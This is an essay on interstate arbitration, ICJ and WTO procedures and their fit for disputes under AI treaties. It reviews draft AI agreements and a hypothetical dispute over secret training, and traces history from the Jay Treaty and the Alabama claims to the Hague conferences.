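# Interstate arbitration and WTO-style panels as models for AI treaty disputes

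## What is binding third-party settlement between states?

In binding third-party settlement, an outsider decides a dispute between states, and the states have a legal duty to obey the decision. The outsider may be a tribunal that the states set up for one case, a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), or a standing court such as the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main judicial body of the United Nations. States have used these procedures for disputes over borders, fishing, tariffs and shared rivers.

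A treaty limiting artificial intelligence would produce disputes too. One government might accuse another of training a forbidden system, and the other might deny it, or admit the training but argue that the treaty allows it. Anyone designing such a treaty would probably start from the procedures that states already know. Under all of these procedures, a state answers to a tribunal only if it has agreed to do so, a condition with no real counterpart in domestic law.

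### From negotiation to courts

Under Article 33 of the Charter of the United Nations, states whose dispute might endanger international peace must first try to resolve it by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement or other peaceful means "of their own choice". These methods differ mainly in how much control the disputing states give up.

| Procedure | What the outsider does | Who controls the outcome | Does the result bind? |
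|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | No outsider takes part | The disputing states | Only if they reach an agreement |
| Mediation | Helps the states talk, and may suggest terms | The disputing states | Only if they reach an agreement |
| Fact-finding (inquiry) | Establishes what happened | The commission controls the findings, the states what follows | Usually not |
| Conciliation | Studies the whole dispute and recommends a settlement | The disputing states | No |
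| Arbitration | Judges chosen for that case decide it | The tribunal | Yes |
| WTO panel | Usually three people rule on a trade complaint | The panel, subject to appeal | Yes, once the WTO adopts the report |
| Standing court | Permanent judges decide the case | The court | Yes |

Settlement becomes binding at the step from conciliation to arbitration. Cambodia and Thailand are currently in conciliation over their maritime claims, under a procedure in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) that one state can start alone. Thailand is taking part, but its government has stressed that the commission's report will not be binding and that the two sides will still have to talk, according to The Star's *Thailand accepts Unclos conciliation with Cambodia but says outcome is not binding* (2026). Lawyers call this compulsory conciliation, which can mislead a newcomer because only the start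 is compulsory. Treaty drafters can decide separately whether one state can begin a procedure and whether the result binds.

A non-binding procedure can still be useful and quick. Members of a South Pacific fisheries organisation can object to its conservation measures, and a review panel then issues findings and recommendations. Russia has objected twice and Ecuador once, and each review took less than three months.

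The main difference between arbitration and a standing court is who picks the judges. In an arbitration, each state usually names one or more. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the ICJ's fifteen judges for nine-year terms. A state with no national on the bench may add a judge of its choice for the case, but that judge has only one vote among many. A government worried about who will judge a case involving its secrets may well prefer arbitration for this reason alone.

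### Consent, case by case or in advance

A national court has power over the people in its territory whether or not they agree to it, but an international tribunal gets its authority to hear a case, called jurisdiction, from the consent of the states involved. States give that consent in two ways.

States can consent case by case, after a dispute has arisen. Eritrea and Yemen did this in the 1990s, when they signed an agreement asking a tribunal to decide who owned certain islands in the Red Sea and then, in a second phase, to draw the maritime boundary. Croatia and Slovenia later did something similar for their land and sea border. The arrangement suits two governments that both want an answer, but it is of little use against a government that has secretly broken a treaty and wants to avoid scrutiny.

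The other way is to consent in advance. The states agree in a treaty that any of them may later start a case without the other's fresh agreement, which gives a tribunal compulsory jurisdiction. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations, offers a model clause under which any dispute about the treaty, including its interpretation or breach, "shall be settled in accordance with the PCA Arbitration Rules 2012". Ukraine relied on advance consent in UNCLOS when it started arbitrations against Russia in 2016 and 2019, and it is hard to imagine Russia signing a special agreement for either.

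States can also accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in advance for legal disputes in general, by depositing a declaration under Article 36 of its Statute. Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number of states with one to 75, according to *International Law in Brief*, a bulletin of the American Society of International Law. That is well under half of the UN's members, and neither the United States nor China is among them. A declaration applies only between states that have made one, and each state may attach exceptions to its own. In August 2023 Canada rewrote its declaration to require, among other things, that a state give at least six months' written notice before suing. That gives Canada time to change its declaration again before a case can be filed. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) treats the change as an effective withdrawal.

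A dispute settlement clause in an AI treaty can look compulsory even though its exceptions leave very little for a tribunal to hear. The exceptions are therefore worth checking before the number of signatories.

### Who decides whether the tribunal may decide?

A state that does not want to be judged often begins by arguing that its consent does not cover the case. If that objection were enough to end the case, any respondent could cancel its advance consent simply by disagreeing. International law therefore lets the tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction. Under Article 36(6) of its Statute, the ICJ settles any dispute about its own jurisdiction. Even conciliators, whose reports are not binding, must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Overlapping Maritime Claims in the Gulf of Thailand*.

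For example, Ukraine's first case against Russia concerned Ukraine's rights as a coastal state in the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov and the Kerch Strait. In May 2018 Russia raised six objections. The most important was that the dispute was really about who owned Crimea, and that a law of the sea tribunal had no authority to decide that.

The five arbitrators ruled unanimously in February 2020. They agreed with Russia that they could not hear any claim that required them to decide, even indirectly, who was sovereign over Crimea (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026). They postponed a decision on the objection about the Sea of Azov and the Kerch Strait, and rejected Russia's other objections. They told Ukraine to rewrite its case within those limits. The final award came on 22 April 2026, nearly ten years after Ukraine filed.

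A tribunal that rules on its own jurisdiction may be tempted to find that it has it. The Crimea ruling is some evidence against this worry, since the arbitrators declined to hear a large part of Ukraine's case. Delay seems to be the more serious problem. The dispute over jurisdiction alone took 21 months, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

A case can continue even if one state stays away. If a party fails to appear before the ICJ, the other may ask the court to rule in its favour, but the judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

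### What a ruling does, and who enforces it

An arbitral award or a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) binds only the states that were parties to the case. A ruling may declare what a treaty means, find that a state broke it, and set out what that state owes. According to the ICJ's *The Court at a glance*, the court's judgments are final and without appeal, and under Article 94 of the UN Charter every member state undertakes to comply with decisions in its own cases.

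After a ruling, compliance is largely up to the losing state, because no world police force can enter a country to carry it out. States comply in most cases, according to UN News (2024). When one refuses to carry out an ICJ judgment, the only remaining recourse is the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The UN Charter provides this route for ICJ judgments but not for arbitral awards. A Harvard Law School primer (2024) described many of the links between the Council and the Court as underused.

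Trade law has a different answer. If the loser does not comply, the winner may get permission to impose economic penalties on it, usually by withdrawing trade benefits. In other words, the winning state does its own enforcing, with a licence. This presumably works better for a large economy than for a small one, and it needs something to withdraw. An AI treaty would have to supply that something, perhaps access to chips or to shared research, because a bare promise to refrain from dangerous training gives the injured state little to take back. (It could resume the dangerous training itself, which would rather defeat the purpose.)

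### Three things states disagree about

States can disagree about what a rule means, about what happened, or about what follows from a breach. Article 36 of the ICJ Statute has separate entries for all of them: the interpretation of a treaty, the existence of a fact that would amount to a breach, and the nature or extent of the reparation. (It also covers questions of international law in general.)

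Suppose a treaty forbids training any AI system with more than a certain amount of computing power. Two governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about what the treaty means. For example, if a state trains an existing model further, does the new computing count by itself, or is it added to the old? They could also disagree about facts, such as whether a particular data centre ran a particular job in March. And if the state did break the limit, someone has to decide the consequences, such as whether it must delete the model, admit inspectors or pay compensation.

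Judges are most comfortable deciding what a text means. When the European Union took the United Kingdom to arbitration over its ban on fishing for sandeel, a small North Sea fish, both sides accepted that the ban existed but disagreed about whether their trade agreement allowed it. Judges are less comfortable establishing facts, and states have sometimes sent factual questions to a commission of inquiry, as Denmark and Britain did after a Danish fishery-protection vessel fired on the Scottish trawler *Red Crusader* in 1961.

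Courts can also investigate facts, but they have limited means of forcing a government to open its files. The ICJ may ask a state for a document and may appoint experts. If the state refuses the request, the Statute provides only that the Court takes formal note of the refusal. Allegations about secret training would depend on facts more than most cases in this field do, and I would expect the existing procedures to struggle with them.

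### What states usually sign up to

Trade agreements give the best picture of what governments will accept, because there are hundreds of them and researchers have coded their terms. In *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions*, Claussen reports that 80% of 727 agreements require the parties to consult each other, 46% provide for arbitration and 23% provide for mediation. Only 5%, or about 36 agreements, have a standing judicial body. The shares add up to more than 100% because many agreements combine several steps, typically talks first and arbitration if the talks fail.

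Arbitration became popular in these agreements only from the 1980s. More ambitious agreements tend to have stronger dispute procedures. Panels commonly have three or five members, with each side picking an equal number and the two sides agreeing on the chair.

The 46% figure needs two qualifications. By one count that Claussen cites, more than half of the agreements with arbitration exclude at least one subject from it, most often competition policy. States have also rarely used the clauses they signed. Asian agreements have fairly elaborate procedures, but no known case under them has ended in a ruling. Most of these procedures have therefore never been tested in a hard case. The clauses may still be useful, since officials often settle problems in the committees that the agreements create, perhaps under the threat of arbitration.

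Claussen notes that procedures between states are also better accepted in trade than in other areas of international law. An AI treaty would touch military and intelligence matters, so I would treat the trade figures as closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

### The Permanent Court of Arbitration

Despite its name, the Permanent Court of Arbitration has no bench of judges and decides no cases itself. It was founded by states in 1899, and 128 states now belong, including the United States, China and Russia. Membership does not oblige a state to arbitrate any dispute.

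The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) has a list of potential arbitrators and an office. According to the PCA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), each member state may name up to four people to the list for renewable six-year terms, and states in a dispute may choose from it. The office, called the International Bureau, acts as registry, giving tribunals the administrative support that a court's own staff would otherwise provide. Its Secretary-General can also help to appoint arbitrators when the parties cannot do so themselves. The PCA has been the registry in 14 of the 15 arbitrations under Annex VII of UNCLOS, the convention's default procedure, and it is the registry for the conciliation between Cambodia and Thailand, where the commission was in place by August, according to the PCA's *PCA Press Release* (2026).

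Disputes between states are a small part of its work. The current list of cases, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Affaires*, has 209 entries:

- 5 arbitrations between states
- 1 conciliation between states
- 1 other proceeding between states
- 90 arbitrations that investors have brought against states
- 102 cases under contracts involving a state or other public body
- 10 other proceedings

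The five arbitrations between states include Pakistan's case against India over the Indus rivers, Ukraine's second case against Russia, and two that Azerbaijan has brought against Armenia.

Because each tribunal is new, the parties can shape the procedure to suit the case. In the sandeel dispute, the arbitrators had 130 days from their appointment to deliver a final report, a much faster pace than in the Black Sea case. The PCA is also considering whether to prepare for AI disputes. In *Interim Report of the Expert Group on the Future Development*, Kaufmann-Kohler and Bethlehem (2025) put on their group's agenda a standing roster of AI specialists and a role for the PCA in emerging AI disputes. They also want to look at wider use of inquiry, mediation and conciliation, which the founding conventions provide for but states have neglected in recent years.

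## What do AI agreements and draft treaties say about disputes?

The first legally binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention of 2024, and researchers have drafted several stricter ones. None of the texts discussed here sends disputes to an independent tribunal, and most only require the two governments to talk. One draft sets out a procedure with deadlines, but it leaves the decision to a political council on which the accused state may have a seat.

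### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September of that year. The convention covers disputes in a single sentence, Article 29. Parties that disagree about its interpretation or application must seek a settlement through negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice". They may also turn to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined, which can help them towards a "friendly settlement" and recommend a reading of the text. The Conference cannot impose a settlement, and arbitration would need new consent from both governments.

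Many of the disputes that people worry about would never reach Article 29, because Article 3 limits what the convention covers. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is excluded altogether. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also excluded, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret training run at a military base would probably be exempt on all three grounds. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, counted these exceptions among the convention's significant regulatory gaps. However, the convention is mainly meant to protect people from harmful uses of AI, so a soft dispute clause is less of a problem than it would be in an arms control treaty.

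The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. According to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, 20 states and the European Union had signed by October 2026. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, the convention still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member states.

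### Stricter drafts with the same clause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) goes much further on substance. It would cap the computing that anyone may use to train a model at 10^21 operations, the elementary multiplications and additions that a chip performs. Yet its dispute clause, Article XII, is close to the Council of Europe's. The parties consult each other and then settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter. If the accused government refuses everything except more talks, the accuser cannot take its complaint to anyone else. The accused could also leave, because a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the withdrawal clause sets no notice period.

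Reviews of AI treaty proposals have paid little attention to dispute settlement. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compared proposals made since 2023 under headings such as risk thresholds, auditing, verification and incentives, but had no heading for dispute settlement. Their own recommended treaty would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause a project whose risks were unacceptable, and the first use of that power would draw objections. Villalobos and Maas complained more broadly that people who propose AI treaties often neglect treaty design.

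Researchers have understandably worked on verification before dispute settlement, because a judge is of little use if nobody can find out what happened in a data centre. But verification produces findings, and a government will usually contest a finding against it.

### A council instead of a court

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much fuller procedure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that an AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. A technical body headed by a Director-General would run the monitoring. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would sit above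 that body.

Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another:

1. The party with the concern notifies the other, and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. The accused party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within 5 days.
3. If that does not resolve the matter, the first party may ask the Council to adjudicate, and may also request an inspection.
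4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

The inspection in step 3 is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that a party finds suspicious. Under Article X, the Council must approve it by consensus. The host state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime officials from a party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No state has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year. The host must also approve the members of the inspection team, which gives it another chance to delay.

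Article XI sets time limits only for the accused state's replies, so the Council has no deadline for its ruling. The article also sets no standard of proof and does not provide for an appeal.

### What the draft borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues modelled Article XI on three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans the production and use of such weapons:

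- Article IX gives a state up to 10 days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved this because digital developments spread quickly, and they thought that even 5 days might prove too long.
- Article XIV lets that convention's own Executive Council help to settle disputes by whatever means it thinks appropriate.
- Article XII lets the Council recommend remedies, including sanctions, and take serious cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

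Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages states to refer suitable disputes to the ICJ, but Article XI of the AI draft, which copies from it, mentions no court. The rule on challenge inspections is almost the reverse of the convention's. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The AI draft requires every Council member to agree to an inspection, including the accused state if it is a member.

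Scher and colleagues chose speed because they hoped governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own if the process took only hours or days. They chose a political body because no AI agreement could work without the United States and China, and because a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They also expected the two countries to insist on checking each other themselves, so under Article X both run their own verification programmes and receive everything the technical body learns.

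These reasons are serious because a great power may well refuse to sign a treaty that lets outside judges rule on its most sensitive projects, and the treaty would then not bind it.

### The accused has a veto

Under Article III, all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council need consensus. Scher and colleagues do not define the word, but it would almost certainly cover a finding of violation or an order to hand over chips. If the United States accused China of a violation, or China accused the United States, the accused state could block the inspection. If evidence emerged anyway, the accused could block the finding and then the penalty. The procedure therefore fails in the most important case, a dispute between the two states with the most advanced AI.

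Other states would face different problems. An accused state outside the Council has no vote, but it may have an ally on the Council that does. A state that brings a complaint needs both the United States and China to agree with it.

With only two members, taking away the accused member's vote would leave the accuser to decide its own case. The draft allows more members to join, which would help somewhat, but they would presumably be allies or rivals of the parties. Without new members, the drafters would have to let in an outside arbitrator.

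Even after a veto, Article XII allows any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take Protective Actions without the Council's prior permission. These may include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base these provisions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns responses to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not regard a training run as one.

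The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, again by consensus, so a Council member that bombed a data centre could block a finding that the bombing was disproportionate. An accused member that blocks a ruling may also lose its best protection, because being cleared by the Council would leave the other side with less excuse to attack. If the Council is deadlocked, the other side has only its own intelligence reports to go on. Scher and colleagues included the dispute procedure to prevent unnecessary Protective Actions, but it seems least able to do that between the two founding members.

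### Leaving the treaty

A state facing an awkward inquiry could also withdraw. Article XV of the draft permits this if the state "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording the Chemical Weapons Convention also uses. Lawyers call such wording self-judging when the state relying on it claims that only it can decide whether the conditions are met. Withdrawal takes 12 months, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. Those terms would deter a state from leaving if they were enforced.

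Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommended only 4 months' notice for withdrawal. Finke considers a rival outside the treaty that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about 4 months to complete, so Finke reasons that members need to be able to leave within that time to stay ahead. But a short notice period helps a violator as much as it helps a worried member. Most of the international disputes described so far have taken far longer than 4 months, so a state could leave the treaty before anyone had ruled on its conduct.

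Governments may also disagree about whether a withdrawal was valid. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but leaves the handling of such cases "beyond the scope" of the paper. On violations, Finke assumes that no member can switch off another's chips and that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. If that is right, a credible outside finding of breach would be useful even if it could not be enforced, because it would damage a reputation more than a rival's accusation would.

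### The sample dispute

An invented case makes it easier to compare dispute procedures. State A and State B have joined a treaty that caps any training run at 10^24 operations. The treaty takes its counting rules and exceptions from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its dispute clause is left blank so readers can apply any procedure to the same facts.

A accuses B of secretly training a model above the cap at a military site. B replies that the treaty permitted the work, that A miscounted the operations, and that the site is a matter of national security.

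The cap is fairly low by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. How long B would need depends on its chips. The draft measures chips against the Nvidia H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below this maximum. If B's chips achieve 40% of it, each performs about 396 trillion operations per second, and 1,000 of them perform about 3.96 × 10^17. At that rate, 10^24 operations take 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 20,000 chips, the same run takes about 35 hours.

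| Utilisation | 1,000 chips reach the cap in | 20,000 chips reach the cap in |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39 days | 47 hours |
| 40% | 29 days | 35 hours |
| 50% | 23 days | 28 hours |

The draft's timetable is too slow for a run that could reach the cap in 35 hours. Even if A complained the moment the run began, B could reach the cap about an hour before it had to acknowledge the letter. No procedure that depends on an exchange of letters could stop such a run, and the time tribunals take to act is a separate problem.

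A smaller cluster is slower but easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 of these chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. In the slow version of the case, there would be time to intervene, but A might not know about the cluster.

### Why the count is hard to settle

B's claim that A has miscounted is stronger than it sounds. If both sides agree that 1,000 chips ran for exactly 27 days, the chips would have performed about 9.2 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation, which is legal, but about 1.04 × 10^24 at 45%, which is not. Satellite images can show that a building was drawing power, but not which of those utilisation figures is correct.

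The two sides could also disagree about what to count. A chip working at 8-bit precision does about twice as many operations per second, which would cut the 29 days to about 15. The draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. It also sets a separate limit, ten times lower, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about three days. If B had started from such a model, most of the argument about the larger cap would be irrelevant. Several shorter runs on the same model, each just under the limit, would again raise the question of whether to add new computing to old.

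Better records would help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) described a form of accounting in which a data centre logs what its chips do and an outside verifier repeats some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. Accurate logs would leave too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. Most of the methods they surveyed need years of further development, although they thought that physical inspections could often be used instead. A secret military site would have no declared jobs to repeat, so the verifier would have to rely on inspection, which B is refusing.

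### B's other answers

B's claim that it had permission should be the easiest to check. Under Article IV of the draft, the technical body can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that its Director-General considers safe, and some of these may exceed the cap. If B had an authorisation for this run, the technical body would have a copy. But B might argue instead that the work fell under a general exemption, which somebody would then have to interpret.

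B's security argument could end the case before anyone inspected the chips, but the draft gives it only limited support. Article VII allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, such as more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, but the technical body must still be able to confirm that no forbidden training is taking place. B would therefore have to argue that its security interests override the treaty, much as the United States did when China challenged its chip export controls at the WTO.

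A tribunal hearing the sample dispute would have to answer at least these questions:

- Did B agree in advance to let this tribunal hear a case about a military site, and who decides if B says that it did not?
- Can B alone determine that the matter concerns its national security, or may the tribunal examine the claim?
- Did an exception permit the run?
- Which operations count towards the cap, and was this a new model or further training of an old one?
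- How many operations did B's chips perform, and which side has to prove the number?
- Can A rely on secret intelligence that it will not show to B, and what may the tribunal conclude if B keeps the site closed?
- How closely should the judges re-examine the technical findings of inspectors or of B's own engineers?
- Can the tribunal order B to stop the run and preserve its records before the final ruling?
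- If B broke the treaty, must it delete the model, and how would anyone know that no copy remained?

Under Article II of the draft, the parties must assume that any unauthorised development in breach of the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, and Article XII permits military action against that kind of activity. A dispute over a few percentage points of utilisation, and so over the number of operations, could therefore decide both whether there was a breach and whether A may bomb the site.

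## How did states come to accept arbitration?

History only partly supports the usual assumption among researchers who draft AI treaties that a great power will not let outsiders judge it. In 1872 Britain, then the world's strongest naval power, let a tribunal with four foreigners among its five members judge its conduct during the American Civil War, and it paid when it lost. Yet by 1914 the great powers had signed dozens of arbitration treaties that excluded any dispute affecting their "vital interests".

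### The Jay Treaty commissions

Historians usually date modern arbitration to the Jay Treaty of 1794, in which Britain and the United States agreed to send three disputes to commissions. The disputes arose from the War of Independence and Britain's new war with France. Each side named the same number of commissioners, who then chose one more, by lot if they could not agree.

The three commissions had uneven results. One determined which river was the St Croix, which settled part of the border with Canada. Another awarded compensation to American owners whose ships Britain had seized, and Britain paid. The third, on American debts to British merchants, broke down in 1799 when its American members walked out, and the United States later settled for a lump sum of £600,000.

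The commission on ships also prompted an early answer to the question of who decides a tribunal's jurisdiction. Its British members doubted that it could hear cases that British courts had already decided. The Lord Chancellor, Britain's senior judge, replied that the commissioners had to decide the limits of their own authority.

### Warships from private shipyards

The Alabama claims arose from a much more dangerous quarrel. In the Civil War of 1861–65, the southern states that tried to leave the United States formed the Confederacy. It had few shipyards, so its agents ordered warships from private British builders. Britain was neutral, and its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 made it a crime to equip a ship in Britain for a foreign war. The agents got around the Act by sending the ships out unarmed and adding the guns elsewhere.

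The most famous of these ships began as hull number 290 in a yard on the Mersey, near Liverpool. American diplomats repeatedly warned the British government about it during construction. The government's legal advice came late, partly because the papers had gone to a law officer who was having a mental breakdown, and the ship left in July 1862 before anyone acted on the order to detain it. Two other ships from Britain brought its equipment and arms to it near Terceira, in the Azores, and it became the *Alabama*. It captured or destroyed about seventy American vessels. *Alabama claims* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) puts the combined toll of the British-built raiders at more than 250 merchant ships, with another 700 moving to foreign flags.

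Britain at first refused to arbitrate the Alabama claims. The foreign secretary, Lord Russell, wrote in 1865 that the government was the sole guardian of its own honour. The two countries signed an agreement to settle the claims in 1869, but the US Senate rejected it by 54 votes to 1. Senator Charles Sumner argued that Britain had prolonged the Civil War and should pay for that as well, which implied a bill of around $2 billion.

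### The Treaty of Washington

The two governments tried again, and signed the Treaty of Washington on 8 May 1871. Britain expressed regret for the escape of the ships without admitting that it had done anything wrong. The treaty then set up a tribunal of five, and The London Gazette's *Decision and Award* records who was to name each member:

| Named by | Arbitrator |
|---|---|
| Queen Victoria | Sir Alexander Cockburn, Lord Chief Justice of England |
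| The US President | Charles Francis Adams, the wartime American minister in London |
| The King of Italy | Count Frederick Sclopis, who presided |
| The President of the Swiss Confederation | Jakob Stämpfli |
| The Emperor of Brazil | Viscount d'Itajubá |

The three neutral members could outvote the other two, so neither side controlled the result. Adams was an odd choice by modern standards, because he had delivered many of the warnings about the *Alabama* himself.

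The treaty also told the arbitrators what law to apply. Under its three rules, a neutral government had to:

1. use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its territory from fitting out or arming a ship that it had reasonable ground to believe was meant for war against a friendly state, and to stop such a ship from leaving;
2. keep both sides from using its ports as a naval base, or for fresh military supplies or recruits;
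3. use due diligence in its ports, and over everyone within its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of these duties.

Due diligence means taking proper care, and a government that takes it has done its duty even if the ship gets away. Britain stressed in its written argument, as printed in The Gazette, that none of the rules required a neutral to prevent such acts "under all circumstances whatever". It also denied that the first and third rules had been the law in 1862, and said it had accepted them voluntarily. The United States, in its case, which the Office of the Historian at the US State Department has put online, cited the Foreign Enlistment Act itself as evidence that Britain had always known its duties. Because the two governments had agreed on the rules beforehand, the arbitrators did not have to settle much of this argument.

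### The indirect claims

The arbitration nearly collapsed anyway. In December 1871 the United States filed a case that claimed for the value of lost ships and cargoes, and also for trade that had moved to foreign flags, higher insurance premiums and the cost of a longer war. The British government believed the treaty had ruled out these "indirect claims", while the American government thought the tribunal should decide. Nobody could say how large the bill might be, and British politicians talked of abandoning the arbitration.

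When the tribunal met again in June 1872, Britain asked for an eight-month adjournment, which might well have ended the arbitration. A few days later, without ruling on whether they had jurisdiction over the indirect claims, the arbitrators announced that international law gave no basis for compensating such losses. Washington accepted this, and Britain dropped its request. This was irregular, since the arbitrators had rejected claims they had not formally heard, but a ruling on jurisdiction either way would probably have driven one government out of the arbitration.

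### The award

The arbitrators gave their decision on 14 September 1872. They took the ships one at a time, as the text reprinted in *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims (1872)* shows:

| Ship | Did Britain fail in its duties? | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | Yes | 5–0 |
| *Florida* | Yes | 4–1 |
| *Shenandoah*, before it reached Melbourne | No | 5–0 |
| *Shenandoah*, from Melbourne onwards | Yes | 3–2 |
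| *Retribution* | No | 3–2 |
| *Georgia*, *Sumter*, *Nashville*, *Tallahassee*, *Chickamauga* | No | 5–0 |
| *Sallie*, *Jefferson Davis*, *Music*, *Boston*, *V. H. Joy* | No finding, for want of evidence | 5–0 |

Four smaller vessels that had served the *Alabama* and the *Florida* shared the fate of the larger ships.

The arbitrators held that a neutral owed diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. They faulted Britain for ignoring the warnings about the *Alabama* and ordering the ship's detention too late. They also faulted officials in British colonial ports for later letting the ship in instead of seizing it. Britain could not excuse itself by saying that its own law gave it too little power. A court in Nassau had cleared the *Florida*, but a domestic acquittal did not settle what Britain owed to another state.

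The tribunal awarded $15.5 million in gold. It voted three to two against adding the cost of hunting the raiders, and unanimously against compensation for earnings that the lost ships might have made. Cockburn agreed, for his own reasons, that Britain was responsible for the *Alabama*, but he refused to sign the award and wrote a very long dissent. He still urged the British public to accept the result, and Britain paid in full in September 1873.

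### Why Britain agreed and paid

Britain had more to lose from letting the precedent stand than from arbitration. It owned the world's largest merchant fleet, and if neutrals were free to let their shipyards build raiders, American yards could supply Britain's enemy in the next war, as British yards had supplied raiders that attacked American trade. That war did not seem far off. In the autumn of 1870, France and Prussia were already fighting, and Russia announced that it would no longer respect treaty limits on its Black Sea navy. Canada would also be hard to defend if relations with Washington got worse.

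Losing was also tolerable for Britain. The award came to about £3.2 million, roughly 4% of the British government's annual revenue. Parliament had already passed a stricter Foreign Enlistment Act in 1870, so the three rules added little to what British law required. The rejection of the indirect claims had also limited the damages somewhat before Britain argued the rest of its case.

Britain could also benefit from other parts of the same treaty. A separate three-member commission heard claims by British subjects against the United States, according to The London Gazette. Another, in Halifax, ruled in 1877 that the United States should pay $5.5 million for access to Canadian fishing grounds. Many in Washington thought this far too high, but the United States paid.

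These conditions are fairly demanding. Britain faced a rival of similar strength, expected to benefit from the rule it had broken, and was arguing about past events. A government accused of secret AI training would be defending a capability it still had and might badly want to keep.

### The Hague Conferences

The success at Geneva encouraged campaigners who wanted arbitration to replace war. Their best opportunity came in 1899, at a conference in The Hague that Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called to discuss limits on armaments. The 26 states that attended could not agree to limit their armies or military budgets, but they adopted a convention on settling disputes peacefully. That convention created the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

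Russia had also proposed making arbitration obligatory for a few subjects, such as postal and telegraph treaties, and Germany refused. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, recorded the German delegate Count Münster's explanation that Germany could mobilise its army faster than any rival and that arbitration would give the others time to catch up. A government with a lead in AI could make the same objection, because if a tribunal can order it to pause while a case is decided, the delay will hurt it more than a state that is behind.

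A second conference, in 1907, brought together 44 states. Of these, 32 voted for a general treaty with some obligatory arbitration, 9 voted against and 3 abstained. Germany was again among the opponents. Because the conference worked by consensus, the plan failed, and the delegates settled for a declaration in favour of the principle. They did agree not to use force to collect contract debts unless the debtor state refused arbitration or ignored the award. Both creditors and debtors stood to gain from this narrow commitment, and it left most of their freedom intact.

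### Vital interests, independence and honour

Governments that wanted a stronger commitment to arbitration signed bilateral treaties. In October 1903 Britain and France agreed to send legal disputes and disputes over the meaning of treaties to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The agreement excluded disputes that affected the "vital interests, the independence, or the honour" of either country, or the interests of third parties. Dozens of later treaties copied the formula.

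The treaties did not define these words or give anyone else the power to apply them, so in practice each government judged for itself whether its honour was at stake. A state that did not want to arbitrate could therefore nearly always find a reason to refuse. Modern exceptions for national security clearly descend from the clause, though tribunals now sometimes review their scope.

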